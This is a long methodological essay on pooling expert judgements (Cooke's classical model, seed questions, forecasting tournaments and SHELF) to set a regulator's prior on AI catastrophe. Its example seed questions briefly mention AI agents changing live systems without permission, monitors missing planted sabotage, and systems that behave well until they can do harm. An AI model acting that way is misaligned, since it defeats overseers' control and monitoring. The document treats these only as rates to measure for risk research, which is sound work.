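Optimising often leaves very few experts with any weight. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens review, one expert received all of it. This can improve on equal weighting. On a panel about how quickly radioactive particles settle on dry surfaces, 13 of the 14 true answers lay above the equal-weight pool's median, and that pool's statistical accuracy was 0.001. One expert scored 0.52 and received all the weight. But a prior for AI catastrophe that rested on one person's opinion would be hard to defend in public,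 and that person would be an obvious target for lobbying.

Cooke and Goossens tell doubtful clients that experts with zero weight can still be valuable, because other experts have already contributed what they know. That may be true of an accurate expert left out by the optimisation, but Carl got no weight because his ranges kept missing the true values. Unweighted experts still affect the result through the intrinsic range. Hanea and Nane describe a panel on melting ice sheets where removing an expert with zero weight lowered the pool's statistical accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3.

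The weights so far are global, meaning each expert has the same weight on every question. Item weights use the information score for each question instead of the average, so experts can reduce their influence by giving wide ranges where they know little. On the target question, Ann's information score is 0.16 and Ben's is 0.45. Item weights would therefore give Ben 57% and Ann 43%, and the pooled median would rise to 1 in 2,700. Item weights gave a better combined score than global weights in 41% of the 74 studies that Hanea and Nane re-ran. When de Nooy (2025), in *Cooke's Classical Model*, removed experts and seeds from 49 studies, item weights and optimised global weights held up better than equal weights. For a contested prior, global weights seem safer, since nobody can gain influence over a target question by giving a narrower range for it.

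Scoring each seed answer separately and adding up the scores can favour badly calibrated experts, as Cooke (2013) argues in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*. He imagines two forecasters who each give a 5% chance of rain on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first, it rains on 5% of the 5% days, 15% of the 15% days and so on. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second forecaster scores higher under a common scoring rule, 0.835 against 0.665. A farmer might well prefer the second forecaster, whose forecasts separate wet days from dry ones perfectly. But a regulator who intends to use the stated probabilities as a prior needs events given a 5% probability to happen about 5% of the time.

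### Asking about a rate

Quantiles make sense only for a quantity that can take many values, so experts cannot give a 5% or 95% quantile for whether a catastrophe will happen next year. Cooke's original book included a version for such yes-or-no events, in which experts sort them into probability bins labelled 10%, 20% and so on. Hanea and Nane report that few analysts have used this version, that it needs many more seeds, and that analysts should not mix yes-or-no questions with quantile questions in one exercise. Rare events need more seeds still, because an analyst checking forecasts of 1 in 1,000 would need several thousand seed events to see a few happen.

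The organisers therefore have to ask about a one-off catastrophe as a rate or a frequency, for instance how many out of a very large number of model-years, under stated conditions, would include one. The number of model-years should be large enough that nobody's answer is zero or one. If an expert considered only 1,000 model-years and thought a single catastrophe most likely, the only lower whole number they could give as their 5% quantile would be zero, which would imply a 5% chance of fewer than zero catastrophes.

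Some experts will still give zero. Analysts usually replace it with a tiny number such as 10⁻⁸, which is harmless when the answers are ordinary percentages. On a logarithmic scale, however, this arbitrary number would become the lowest quantile and extend the range in both directions. In the example, the top of the range would rise from 1 in 32 to 1 in 25, so an expert who thought catastrophe impossible would slightly raise the pooled mean. It would be better to ask the expert for a nonzero number.

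The analyst chooses the logarithmic scale. A uniform background would instead spread probability evenly over the rates themselves. This would raise the probability that Ann gives to a rate above 1 in 1,000 from 27.5% to 46%, even though her quantiles had not changed. Carl's information score on this question would rise from 0.75 to about 7, mostly because his rates are small. The overshoot would also extend the range below zero, which is impossible for a rate. Hanea and Nane's rule of thumb is to use the logarithmic background when the answers span more than four factors of ten. They admit that the rule is based on experience, not theory, but the case for it is strong for rates of catastrophe.

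### Choosing the seed questions

Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by whether they come from the same domain as the target questions or an adjacent one, and by whether they are predictions, whose answers nobody knows yet, or retrodictions, whose answers exist but have not been seen by the experts. The AI examples in this table are invented.

| Type of seed question | Example for AI | Hanea and Nane's rating |
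|---|---|---|
| Domain, prediction | How many serious AI incidents will a regulator's next quarterly report list? | Most desirable |
| Domain, retrodiction | In an unpublished test last year, what share of attacks got past a model's safeguards? | Reasonably desirable |
| Adjacent, prediction | How many critical software flaws will vendors report next month? | Reasonably desirable |
| Adjacent, retrodiction | How often did emergency stops fail in a past survey of factory robots? | Last resort |

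An advantage of using predictions as seed questions is that nobody can look up the answers. If a remote panel answers retrodictions, which are questions about past events, Hanea and Nane recommend having a facilitator on the call. They also recommend giving seeds the same format as the target questions, so a panel that will estimate rates should have seeds about rates. One or two specialists should help write the questions, and they cannot then serve on the panel.

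A seed question should require judgement, since a test of memory would reveal little about how well someone handles uncertainty, but the experts also need some relevant knowledge to apply. In a study of space debris, the seed questions were about how many tracked fragments had entered orbit in particular years between 1961 and 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens consider these seeds a failed choice. They describe another study, on Dutch flood defences, whose target questions were about how far predicted water levels would differ from measured ones at more than 3.5 metres above the baseline. Its seeds were about the same difference at about 2 metres, where measurements existed. Seeds for AI catastrophe would require a similar but much larger extrapolation, from incidents that have happened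 to ones that have not.

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop that lasts a day or more and has up to 35 target questions. Both figures are based on experience, not experiments. With 15 seeds and 35 targets, an expert who gives three quantiles per question must provide 150 numbers, and Cooke and Goossens found that fatigue sets in after two hours. They estimate that a typical study takes one to three person-months, including time to develop the seeds.

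### What ten seeds can and cannot distinguish

Ten seeds are enough to show that Carl is poorly calibrated, but too few to rank Ann and Ben. In Hanea and Nane's version of the example, the experts who scored 0.83 and 0.39 gave identical 5% and 95% quantiles on every seed and differed only in four medians. The lower-scoring expert's medians were exactly right on those four questions. A true answer equal to the median counts as falling below it, so the exact medians made the counts in the two middle intervals less balanced. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good and ignoring differences between good scores. The weighting formula, however, uses the scores at face value, including the twofold difference between Ann's and Ben's.

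Luck can also hide serious overconfidence. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time still has a one in six chance of capturing at least eight of the true answers on ten seeds. Cooke calculates that someone this overconfident has a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated colleague on ten seeds, and a 24% chance on five. More seeds make overconfidence much easier to detect. If two-tenths of the true answers fall in each outer interval and three-tenths in each inner one, statistical accuracy is 0.10 with ten seeds, which passes a 0.05 cutoff, and 0.006 with twenty, which fails.

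Removing one seed question commonly changes an expert's statistical accuracy by a factor of three or more. In one panel with eight experts and 23 seed questions, Cooke removed each question in turn and recalculated the weights. One expert's weight ranged from 41% to 100%, and another's from 0% to 59%. A regulator should ask for this check before accepting a prior that depends on the exact weights.

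The seed questions may also provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. Suppose all ten ask about AI test results in the same quarter, and progress turns out faster than anyone expected. Most of the true answers will then lie above the experts' medians, and the formula will treat these as separate errors even though they share one cause. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that this makes accurate experts look inaccurate. In his simulations, the standard score fell below 0.05 for up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, instead of the expected 5%.

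Cooke treats independence as a quality the client wants in an expert, not as an assumption about the expert's distribution. An expert who would widen later ranges after seeing the first few answers still has something to learn, and the client would prefer one who doesn't. Calleo replies, in effect, that no expert could meet this standard, because even an ideal forecaster with exactly the right distribution for each seed will make related errors when the seeds share a cause.

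Calleo's simplest correction is to replace M in the formula with a smaller, effective number of seeds. Software already had a setting for this, called calibration power, but there was no principled way to choose its value. He estimates that the 18 to 21 seeds in three social-science studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the ten seeds in the example were equivalent to six independent ones, Ann would score 0.91, Ben 0.62 and Carl 0.029. Carl would still fall below the cutoff, but Ann and Ben would have almost equal weights. Adding more seeds of the same kind has limited value, because if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25 after allowing for what the expert knows, no number of them can carry more information than about 15 independent seeds.

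The correction is uncertain because all the experts are scored against the same true answers. When most of them miss in the same direction, an analyst can't easily tell whether one unexpected event affected many of the answers or the whole field shares a mistaken belief. This distinction is important for AI risk, and the best protection is to choose seed questions whose answers depend on different causes.

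### Other ways to measure statistical accuracy

The standard score depends only on which interval each true answer falls in. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) compared it with four scores that use the true answer's exact position in the expert's distribution. If an expert gave a 30% probability to values below the true answer, the answer's position is 0.3. An accurate expert's positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The paper, which Cooke co-wrote, used 6,864 assessments by 530 experts in 49 studies.

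Finding an exact position requires assuming how probability is distributed between and beyond the quantiles. The researchers tried the usual stepped distribution, which spreads probability evenly within each interval, and a smooth curve called the metalog.

| Scoring rule | What it measures | Experts above 0.05, stepped | Experts above 0.05, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square (standard) | Number of true answers in each interval | 27% | 27% |
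| Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) | Closeness of each true answer to the expert's median, one seed at a time | 32% | 18% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Largest departure from an even spread | 58% | 49% |
| Cramér–von Mises | Total departure from an even spread | 62% | 48% |
| Anderson–Darling | Total departure, counting the tails more heavily | 46% | 17% |

Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Cramér–von Mises are relatively insensitive to the tails, where overconfidence shows, so their higher pass rates do not mean that the experts were more accurate than the chi-square score suggests. This insensitivity also makes them a poor choice for catastrophes. CRPS fails to detect experts who consistently guess too high or too low, and it gives better scores to those whose ranges are too wide, so an accurate expert could gain weight by overstating their uncertainty. Anderson–Darling looks more promising,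 but its results depend heavily on the assumed curve. The chi-square score needs no curve, and Rongen and colleagues recommend keeping it as the default until someone has tested Anderson–Darling further.

With the stepped distribution and chi-square scoring, the pools' average statistical accuracy was 0.32 with equal weights, 0.40 with performance weights and 0.55 with performance weights and an optimised cutoff. Performance weights did better than equal weights under every rule except CRPS. But the same seeds were used to set the weights and to judge the pools, which biases the comparison towards performance weights. The benefit of optimising also depended partly on using the same rule to optimise and to judge. When the researchers optimised with Kolmogorov–Smirnov and judged the pool by chi-square, the average was only 0.39. They note that a plain 5% cutoff often gives nearly the same answer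 as an optimised one while keeping more experts, which seems to make it the better choice for a regulator.

They also tested the curves on studies where experts had given five quantiles, by hiding the 25% and 75% quantiles and trying to recover them from the other three. Neither curve recovered them well, so an analyst who needs the shape of an expert's distribution should ask for more quantiles.

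### When every expert scores badly

Individual experts usually have low statistical accuracy. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of the 322 experts in the pre-2006 data scored below 0.05. Pools did much better, with only 6.7% of the equal-weight and optimised pools across 74 studies falling below that level, though they were again scored on the seed questions used to set the weights. Pooling can help even when no individual is accurate, because the combined distribution of overconfident experts who disagree is wide.

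The formula produces weights even when every expert scores badly. If three equally informative experts have statistical accuracies of 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million, the first receives 99% of the weight, despite results that an accurate expert would almost never produce. Analysts used to deal with this by lowering the calibration power, which brings the scores closer together. Hanea and Nane now think equal weights are much better in such cases and would adjust the calibration power only to compare studies with different numbers of seed questions.

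Equal weights can fail too. Four experts assessed how radioactive material moves through soil and answered 31 seed questions. The best expert, the performance-weighted pool and the equal-weight pool all scored about 0.0001. Cooke and Goossens re-examined the data, found no satisfactory explanation, and attributed the result to a small panel and bad luck. The organisers of an AI elicitation should decide beforehand what they will do if this happens, such as recruiting a second panel or declining to issue a prior. If they wait until the scores are in, they will also have seen the experts' answers to the target questions, and may find it easier to excuse bad scores when they like those answers.

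## Whether good answers to seed questions predict good judgement about catastrophes

Weighting experts by their seed scores makes sense only if experts who do well on seed questions also do well on target questions. Hanea and Nane call this one of the main assumptions of the classical model. Researchers have often checked whether experts who do well on some seed questions do well on others from the same study. A regulator also needs to know whether good answers to ordinary questions predict good judgement about rare or distant events. This is much harder to check, because most of those events have not happened.

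### Holding back some of the seed questions

In most studies, researchers never learn the answers to the target questions, so they use cross-validation. They set the experts' weights using some of the seed questions (the training set) and score the resulting pool on the rest (the test set).

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested how well the model performed on questions not used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights, and scored the pooled judgement on the removed question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good 21% of the time. Clemen compared equal weighting to an index fund, which stock-market experts never seem able to beat.

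Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, argued that Clemen's method was biased because removing a question shifts weight from the experts who answered it well to those who answered it badly, and the pool is then tested on that same question. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails they have done equally well, so the pooled probability of heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled probability of the removed tail is only 32%. If the analyst removes a head instead, its pooled probability is also 32%. Over all ten tosses, the pool's likelihood falls to about a hundredth of what it should be.

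Cooke instead took 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions, split each study's questions in half, and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. He gives the probability of this happening by chance as 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins; for 20 or more it is 0.0047. Both figures also assume that the comparisons are independent, although each pair comes from the same experts. A win also doesn't show that the pool was accurate. Two of the wins came from the panel on radioactive material in soil, where neither pool's statistical accuracy was above 0.001 on either half.

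### The out-of-sample penalty

Colson and Cooke applied a more thorough method to 33 studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015. They used about 80% of the seed questions for training and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over every possible split. With ten seed questions, there are 45 ways to train on eight and test on two.

Performance weights had a higher combined score (statistical accuracy multiplied by information) than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. On new questions, their score was on average 1.44 times that of equal weights. The ratio was 3.36 when the same questions both set the weights and tested the pool, so most of the apparent advantage disappeared on new questions.

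The remaining advantage came from narrower distributions. On the test questions, performance weights had about twice the information of equal weights but only about 75% of their statistical accuracy. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the analysis to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and found the same pattern. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the studies, but their statistical accuracy averaged 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly accurate forecaster would average about 0.5.

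That is a small loss of accuracy for distributions roughly half as wide, which would be worthwhile for many purposes. It is less attractive for a prior on catastrophe, because a distribution that is too narrow could leave out the upper tail, where the danger lies. Overconfidence is also even harder to detect with two or three test questions than with ten seed questions.

In Colson and Cooke's data, the ratio of the two scores varied widely between studies, from 0.44 in one to about 7.5 in another. Neither the number of experts nor the number of seed questions predicted which studies would do well. The best predictor was the statistical accuracy of the best expert, so performance weighting seems to help most when at least one person on the panel is good at judging uncertainty. Colson and Cooke suggest running this check on each new study and considering equal weights if performance weights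 do better only on the questions used to set them.

Cross-validation is also limited, because each split of the seed questions produces different weights. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the experts' weights from every possible set of 13 questions, 560 in all. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them each received no weight from some sets and all of it from others. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method but cannot validate a study's particular pool.

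### Are some experts really better?

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts' scores differ only because of luck, tiredness and the choice of questions. For each study, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel, creating imaginary experts who each had a random mix of real answers. They repeated this 1,000 times. If the real experts differed only by chance, their scores should have looked like those of the imaginary ones.

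They did not. By chance alone, the real panel's average statistical accuracy should have exceeded the 95% quantile of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the experts may be interchangeable in about a fifth of panels, where performance weights would have no real differences between experts to reflect.

This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better on a given set of seed questions, but it doesn't show why. They may be good at judging uncertainty in general, or they may know the subject of the seed questions particularly well. Shuffling the answers would reveal a difference in either case, but only a general skill would carry over to a target question on another subject. Cooke and colleagues warn that cross-validation results might not extend to the target questions if the differences come from something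 peculiar to the seed questions.

Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2021), in *What is a Good Calibration Question?*, tested weights based on seed questions, many of which came from outside the field. Performance weights again beat equal weights on the combined score but not on statistical accuracy, and weights set with irrelevant questions did about as well as weights set with relevant ones. This probably doesn't reflect a general skill, because the experts could not adapt their knowledge to very different fields, and their scores on the questions that set the weights did not accurately predict their scores on irrelevant ones. Hemming and colleagues recommend equal weights when analysts cannot find relevant seed questions. An AI panel with no good seed questions should probably follow this advice, since questions from a distant field would make the weights look scientific without giving much reason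 to trust them.

### Why best guesses are not enough

The seed data give a strong reason to pool experts' full distributions rather than average their best guesses, even though averaging best guesses would take less work. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while pooling their full distributions gave medians close to 200, whether or not the experts were weighted by performance.

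Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, collected 10,189 forecasts by 698 experts on 40 panels, treated each expert's median as a best guess, and divided its error by the true answer. The errors had a fat-tailed distribution, so enormous ones kept appearing and the average did not converge as he added more forecasts. Across the 49 studies that Cooke and colleagues had examined earlier, the average of the experts' medians was wrong by a mean of 1,472 times the true answer. The median of the experts' pooled distribution was wrong by a mean of 3.8 times the true answer with equal weights and 2.2 times with performance weights.

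A few extreme cases dominate those means. With geometric means, which extreme cases affect much less, the error from averaging medians was 1.46 times that of the equal-weight pool and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* also found milder tails in other data, fatter than those of a normal curve but close to those of distributions whose averages converge as the sample grows. Part of the difference may be due to Cooke's measure, since dividing by the true answer inflates errors on questions where that answer is tiny. To check this for averaged forecasts, he left out questions with true answers below 0.1, and the average error still kept growing.

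This problem matters here because the true rate of a catastrophe is likely to be tiny. Ann, Ben and Carl's medians average to about 1 in 2,700, which is almost entirely Ben's answer divided by three. This average matches neither the median of their equal-weight pool (1 in 33,000) nor its mean (1 in 610). Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, concludes that analysts should not combine best guesses at all. He finds that adding experts makes an average of best guesses worse but improves a panel's statistical accuracy when the experts give distributions.

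### A tournament on existential risk

All this evidence comes from questions whose answers soon became known. Taleb and Tetlock, quoted in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), wrote in 2013 that nobody had worked out how to run a forecasting tournament for probabilities far below 1%, and that one would take longer than a human lifetime to finish. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

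The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to find such proxies. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments on short-run questions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that gave participants incentives to forecast accurately and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. In the final stage, groups read each other's forecasts and arguments and could revise their own.

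The organisers could not pay people for being right about the year 2100. They offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030, and on some questions they also rewarded participants for predicting their peers' answers, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Rewarding people for predicting their peers' answers encourages them to think carefully about others' views, but someone can win the reward by knowing which views are fashionable.

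*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed this. A good record on short-run questions might have shown which group to believe.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four were about AI progress: scores on three standard tests (MATH, which consists of competition problems, MMLU, which has exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts), and when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

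| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Both were also too optimistic about climate technology, but there the experts' error was larger. The experts' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

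The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules are hard to beat on these questions. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, though there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

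The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each person's short-run accuracy with their beliefs about long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### What a correlation near zero means

The comparison was between people's short-run accuracy and their opinions about 2100. Nobody knows the right answers to those questions yet, so the data cannot show that short-run accuracy is irrelevant to judging catastrophes.

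Even if good short-run forecasters are better judges of long-run risk, their short-run accuracy would correlate with how high they put that risk only if worse forecasters tended to err in one direction. If half of the worse forecasters put the risk too high and half too low, the better ones would have the same average estimate and merely disagree less. It would therefore be useful to compare how widely estimates vary among the most and least accurate short-run forecasters, although close agreement among the most accurate could mean that they shared a mistake.

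Luck also makes the result less certain. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) uses a mathematical model of tournaments to show that even 100 questions are not enough to separate skill reliably from luck. With 169 participants, a measured correlation of zero has a margin of error of about 0.15. If scores on the 38 questions had a correlation of only 0.5 with people's lasting accuracy, the correlation between lasting accuracy and beliefs about risk could be as high as 0.3 and still be consistent with a measured correlation of zero.

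The result does show that these seed questions gave no basis for choosing between the camps. An analyst who had used them to weight the participants would have reached roughly the same estimate of long-run risk as with equal weights. But if the method had given all the weight to two or three people, the estimate would have depended mostly on who those people were.

Taken alone, the four AI questions favour the experts. If we treat each group's average probabilities as one forecaster's and the four outcomes as independent, the results are 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But unexpectedly fast progress probably explains much of all four outcomes. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is only about three. An analyst's choice of seed questions can therefore help one camp, which gives interested parties a reason to influence that choice.

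A threefold advantage in forecasting AI progress also doesn't transfer directly to forecasting catastrophe. Someone could expect rapid progress and still think safeguards will hold, or expect slow progress and think even modest systems are dangerous. None of the four questions tested judgement about safeguards or how much harm would follow if they failed.

The next group of questions will resolve in 2030, and the results will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years view long-run risk differently from those who don't. A regulator who needs a prior before then will have to find better seed questions.

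### Candidate seeds for an AI panel

The questions in this table are invented examples, and the grades are for use in setting weights.

| Type of seed | Example | Skill it tests | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of a known failure | In 10 million logged tasks, how often did an AI agent change a live system without permission? | Estimating a low rate per unit of exposure | Good |
| Unpublished evaluation result | In next month's test, what share of planted sabotage attempts will a monitor miss? | Judging what AI systems and safeguards can do | Good for safeguards, fair for capabilities |
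| Count in a forthcoming incident summary | How many incidents involving injury will the next quarterly summary list? | Projecting trends and reporting habits | Fair |
| Failure rate in another technology | How many large dams failed per 100,000 dam-years between 1960 and 1980? | Estimating how often disasters happen | Poor |

Seed questions about **known failures** are the closest in form to the target question, since both concern a rate per unit of exposure. Organisers can choose failures of increasing rarity, such as an agent attempting a forbidden action, a monitor missing the attempt, and the action then damaging something. A failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks would appear about 100 times in 10 million, enough to estimate its rate to within about 20%. If the experts' ranges capture the common rates but miss the rare ones, the organisers have reason to suspect that the experts'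 ranges for catastrophe are too narrow. Known failures still differ greatly from catastrophes. A catastrophe may require several safeguards to fail together, or a system that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do harm, and routine logs may contain neither. Developers also own most of the logs, so they would have to give the analyst figures that no one on the panel had seen.

**Evaluation results** cover one or two steps in the path to a catastrophe. Experts already forecast some of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that predicts near-term results on a benchmark measuring how long a task AI systems can complete. The tournament suggests that questions about capabilities can distinguish between forecasters, but they test only whether someone expects AI to improve quickly. Results from tests of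 safeguards are more relevant to judgement about catastrophes, because a catastrophe usually requires safeguards to fail. Organisers should use results from several developers and several kinds of test, because otherwise one surprise could determine most of the answers.

**Incident counts** belong to the type that Hanea and Nane rate most highly, predictions from the experts' own field, but they resemble questions about catastrophe less than that rating suggests. A count depends on how many incidents companies report as well as how many happen, so an expert might predict it well by knowing how companies report. Extending the past trend may also be enough for a good prediction, as it often was in the tournament. Organisers can check this by building ranges from past changes in the count and scoring them as they would an expert's. If few panel members score better than these ranges, the question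 is a poor test of expertise.

**Failure rates in other technologies** are the only seed questions here about actual disasters. But most AI experts know little about dams, and the study by Hemming and colleagues gives little reason to expect their performance to carry over. In a more relevant exercise, the organisers would describe a technology as it was before its first disaster, without naming it, and ask for its failure rate over the following decades. They would have to include technologies that never had a disaster, or the panel would learn to expect one. The exercise would be good practice in thinking about low rates but a weak basis for weighting the experts' answers.

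Even the better seed questions are more useful for detecting bad judgement than for ranking good judges. If an expert's 90% ranges keep missing the rates of failures that happen every week, a regulator has little reason to trust that expert's range for something that has never happened. But an expert who does well on those frequent failures may still be wrong about catastrophe. For an AI panel, it therefore seems best to exclude experts whose seed scores fall below a cutoff fixed in advance and weight the rest equally. The organisers should also publish the equal-weight pool of the whole panel, so readers can see how much the exclusions changed the prior.

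## Reaching a group distribution by discussion: the SHELF protocol

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, brings experts together so that they can point out mistakes in each other's reasoning. Seed questions can reveal that an expert judges uncertainty badly, but they don't provide this opportunity. O'Hagan describes a typical session in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*. In July 2014, he led five health experts in judging, for the UK Department of Health, how much the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035.

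### Preparing the panel

O'Hagan recommends a group of four to eight experts. He would leave out anyone who tends to defer to another member, and anyone, however eminent, who is too firm in their opinions to consider other people's. Those with very firm opinions can send their judgements in writing instead.

Before the meeting, the organisers compile the relevant evidence in a dossier, and the experts add anything missing. Without a dossier, people tend to rely on whatever comes to mind most easily, often recent work or their own. For an AI panel, the organisers must also decide whether to include past incident reports. If the experts take those reports into account, a regulator cannot later use them to update the prior without counting them twice.

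The experts then practise on a training question. In 2014, the training and a review of the dossier took all morning, and work on the real question began at 2.15 p.m. Written instructions alone may not be enough. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried a remote method, the experts' answers showed that they had either not read or not understood the emailed instructions.

### Private judgements

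Each expert first writes down the lowest and highest plausible values. The facilitator then asks them to imagine someone reporting that the true value lies just outside those limits. An expert who would suspect a mistake can keep the limits, but one who thinks the report could be right should widen them. Starting with the extremes makes experts consider the whole range before they settle on a best estimate, which helps counter overconfidence.

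The expert next judges the median, the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. The expert then divides each half into two equally likely parts, which gives the lower and upper quartiles (the 25% and 75% quantiles). Some facilitators instead use tertiles, which divide the whole range into three equally likely parts. O'Hagan thinks it unwise to rely on 5% and 95% quantiles, as Cooke's model usually does, because people judge them poorly.

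In the roulette method, the expert distributes chips among about ten bins, each covering part of the plausible range. An expert who puts three chips in one bin and one in another judges the first to be three times as likely to contain the true value. Experts find this easy, but they tend to spread the chips too evenly or arrange them in a pleasing shape. O'Hagan asked people on a course how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. On average, they gave a 7.7% probability to fewer than 60 medals when that was one category, and 10.4% when he split it into two. The sample was small, but if the effect is real, adding a bin for very high rates could make a catastrophe look more likely.

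Software fits a curve to each expert's answers, and the facilitator shows all the curves to the group. The curves do not need to fit perfectly because their main purpose is to start the discussion.

### Discussion and the imagined observer

The facilitator asks the experts to explain why their judgements differ, citing the dossier where possible. The facilitator should also encourage quieter members to speak, and make sure an argument doesn't gain weight just because more than one person makes it. The discussion continues as long as it produces new ideas, which can be several hours.

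The experts will still disagree after the discussion. In SHELF, the facilitator therefore asks them what a rational impartial observer might reasonably believe after seeing their private judgements and hearing the discussion. The experts can keep their own opinions while agreeing on the observer's. For example, an expert who still thinks the rate of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 per model-year might accept that the observer would have found a colleague's case for a lower rate fairly convincing. The observer can give little weight to a popular opinion if the arguments for it were poor, so the result is not an average or a vote.

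SHELF's group distribution is meant to represent the observer's beliefs, which also answers O'Hagan's question about any combined distribution: "Whose probability distribution is this?" A pooled distribution, by contrast, does not represent the beliefs of any person.

One objection to SHELF is that its rational impartial observer is imaginary, so nobody can check what the observer believes. Two rational and impartial people could also hear the same discussion and reach different conclusions, and an expert can present a personal opinion as what any sensible outsider would think. But nobody can check a real expert's private beliefs either. Readers can check whether the recorded arguments justify the move from the private judgements to the group's, and analysts can test the group on questions with known answers. This seems to answer the objection about checking, but it does not show that only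 one set of beliefs is reasonable. A regulator with enough money could give two panels the same dossier and measure how much their distributions for the observer differ.

O'Hagan reports that, in his experience, experts have always agreed on the observer's distribution. This record is less impressive than it sounds because following his advice would exclude the people most likely to refuse. He also has an interest in the method because he works as a consultant on it, as he discloses in a 2023 lecture, *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*.

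### Agreeing and recording the distribution

O'Hagan prefers to change the form of the question for the group judgement, because experts who have already given medians may simply haggle over a compromise. The facilitator can choose three values and ask for the observer's probability that the true value lies above or below each. The outer two should each have a probability of about 20% to 30% beyond them. The middle one should be slightly off centre, so that nobody can answer 50% without thinking.

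The software then fits several standard curves, and the facilitator explains what each implies. In 2014, the group rejected a symmetrical curve because their judgements were asymmetrical. They chose one that gave zero probability to a fall of more than 2% in the illness rate, which was not strictly realistic, but they thought such a fall unlikely enough to ignore.

The facilitator records each step on a template, but the 2014 record is incomplete. The group gave a 20% probability to a rise of more than 4%, although only one of the five experts had privately put it below 25%. O'Hagan says the group had reasons for this figure when questioned, but nobody wrote them down. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the experts had learned something or succumbed to groupthink.

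### A worked example with a very small rate

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl enter a SHELF session with medians of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1 million per model-year for the rate of AI catastrophe. If they used the roulette method with ten equal bins between zero and 1 in 100, all three medians would fall in the first bin or on its upper edge. The bins should instead cover equal ratios, such as 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. But with 20 chips, each chip represents a probability of 5%, so nobody can give a bin a probability between zero and 5%.

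After the discussion, the experts agree that the observer's quartiles would be 1 in 500,000, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 5,000. The facilitator should question the 1 in 5,000, because the upper quartile of the experts' equal-weight pool is about 1 in 860. If nobody can name an argument that justifies the lower figure, the discussion may have made the group overconfident.

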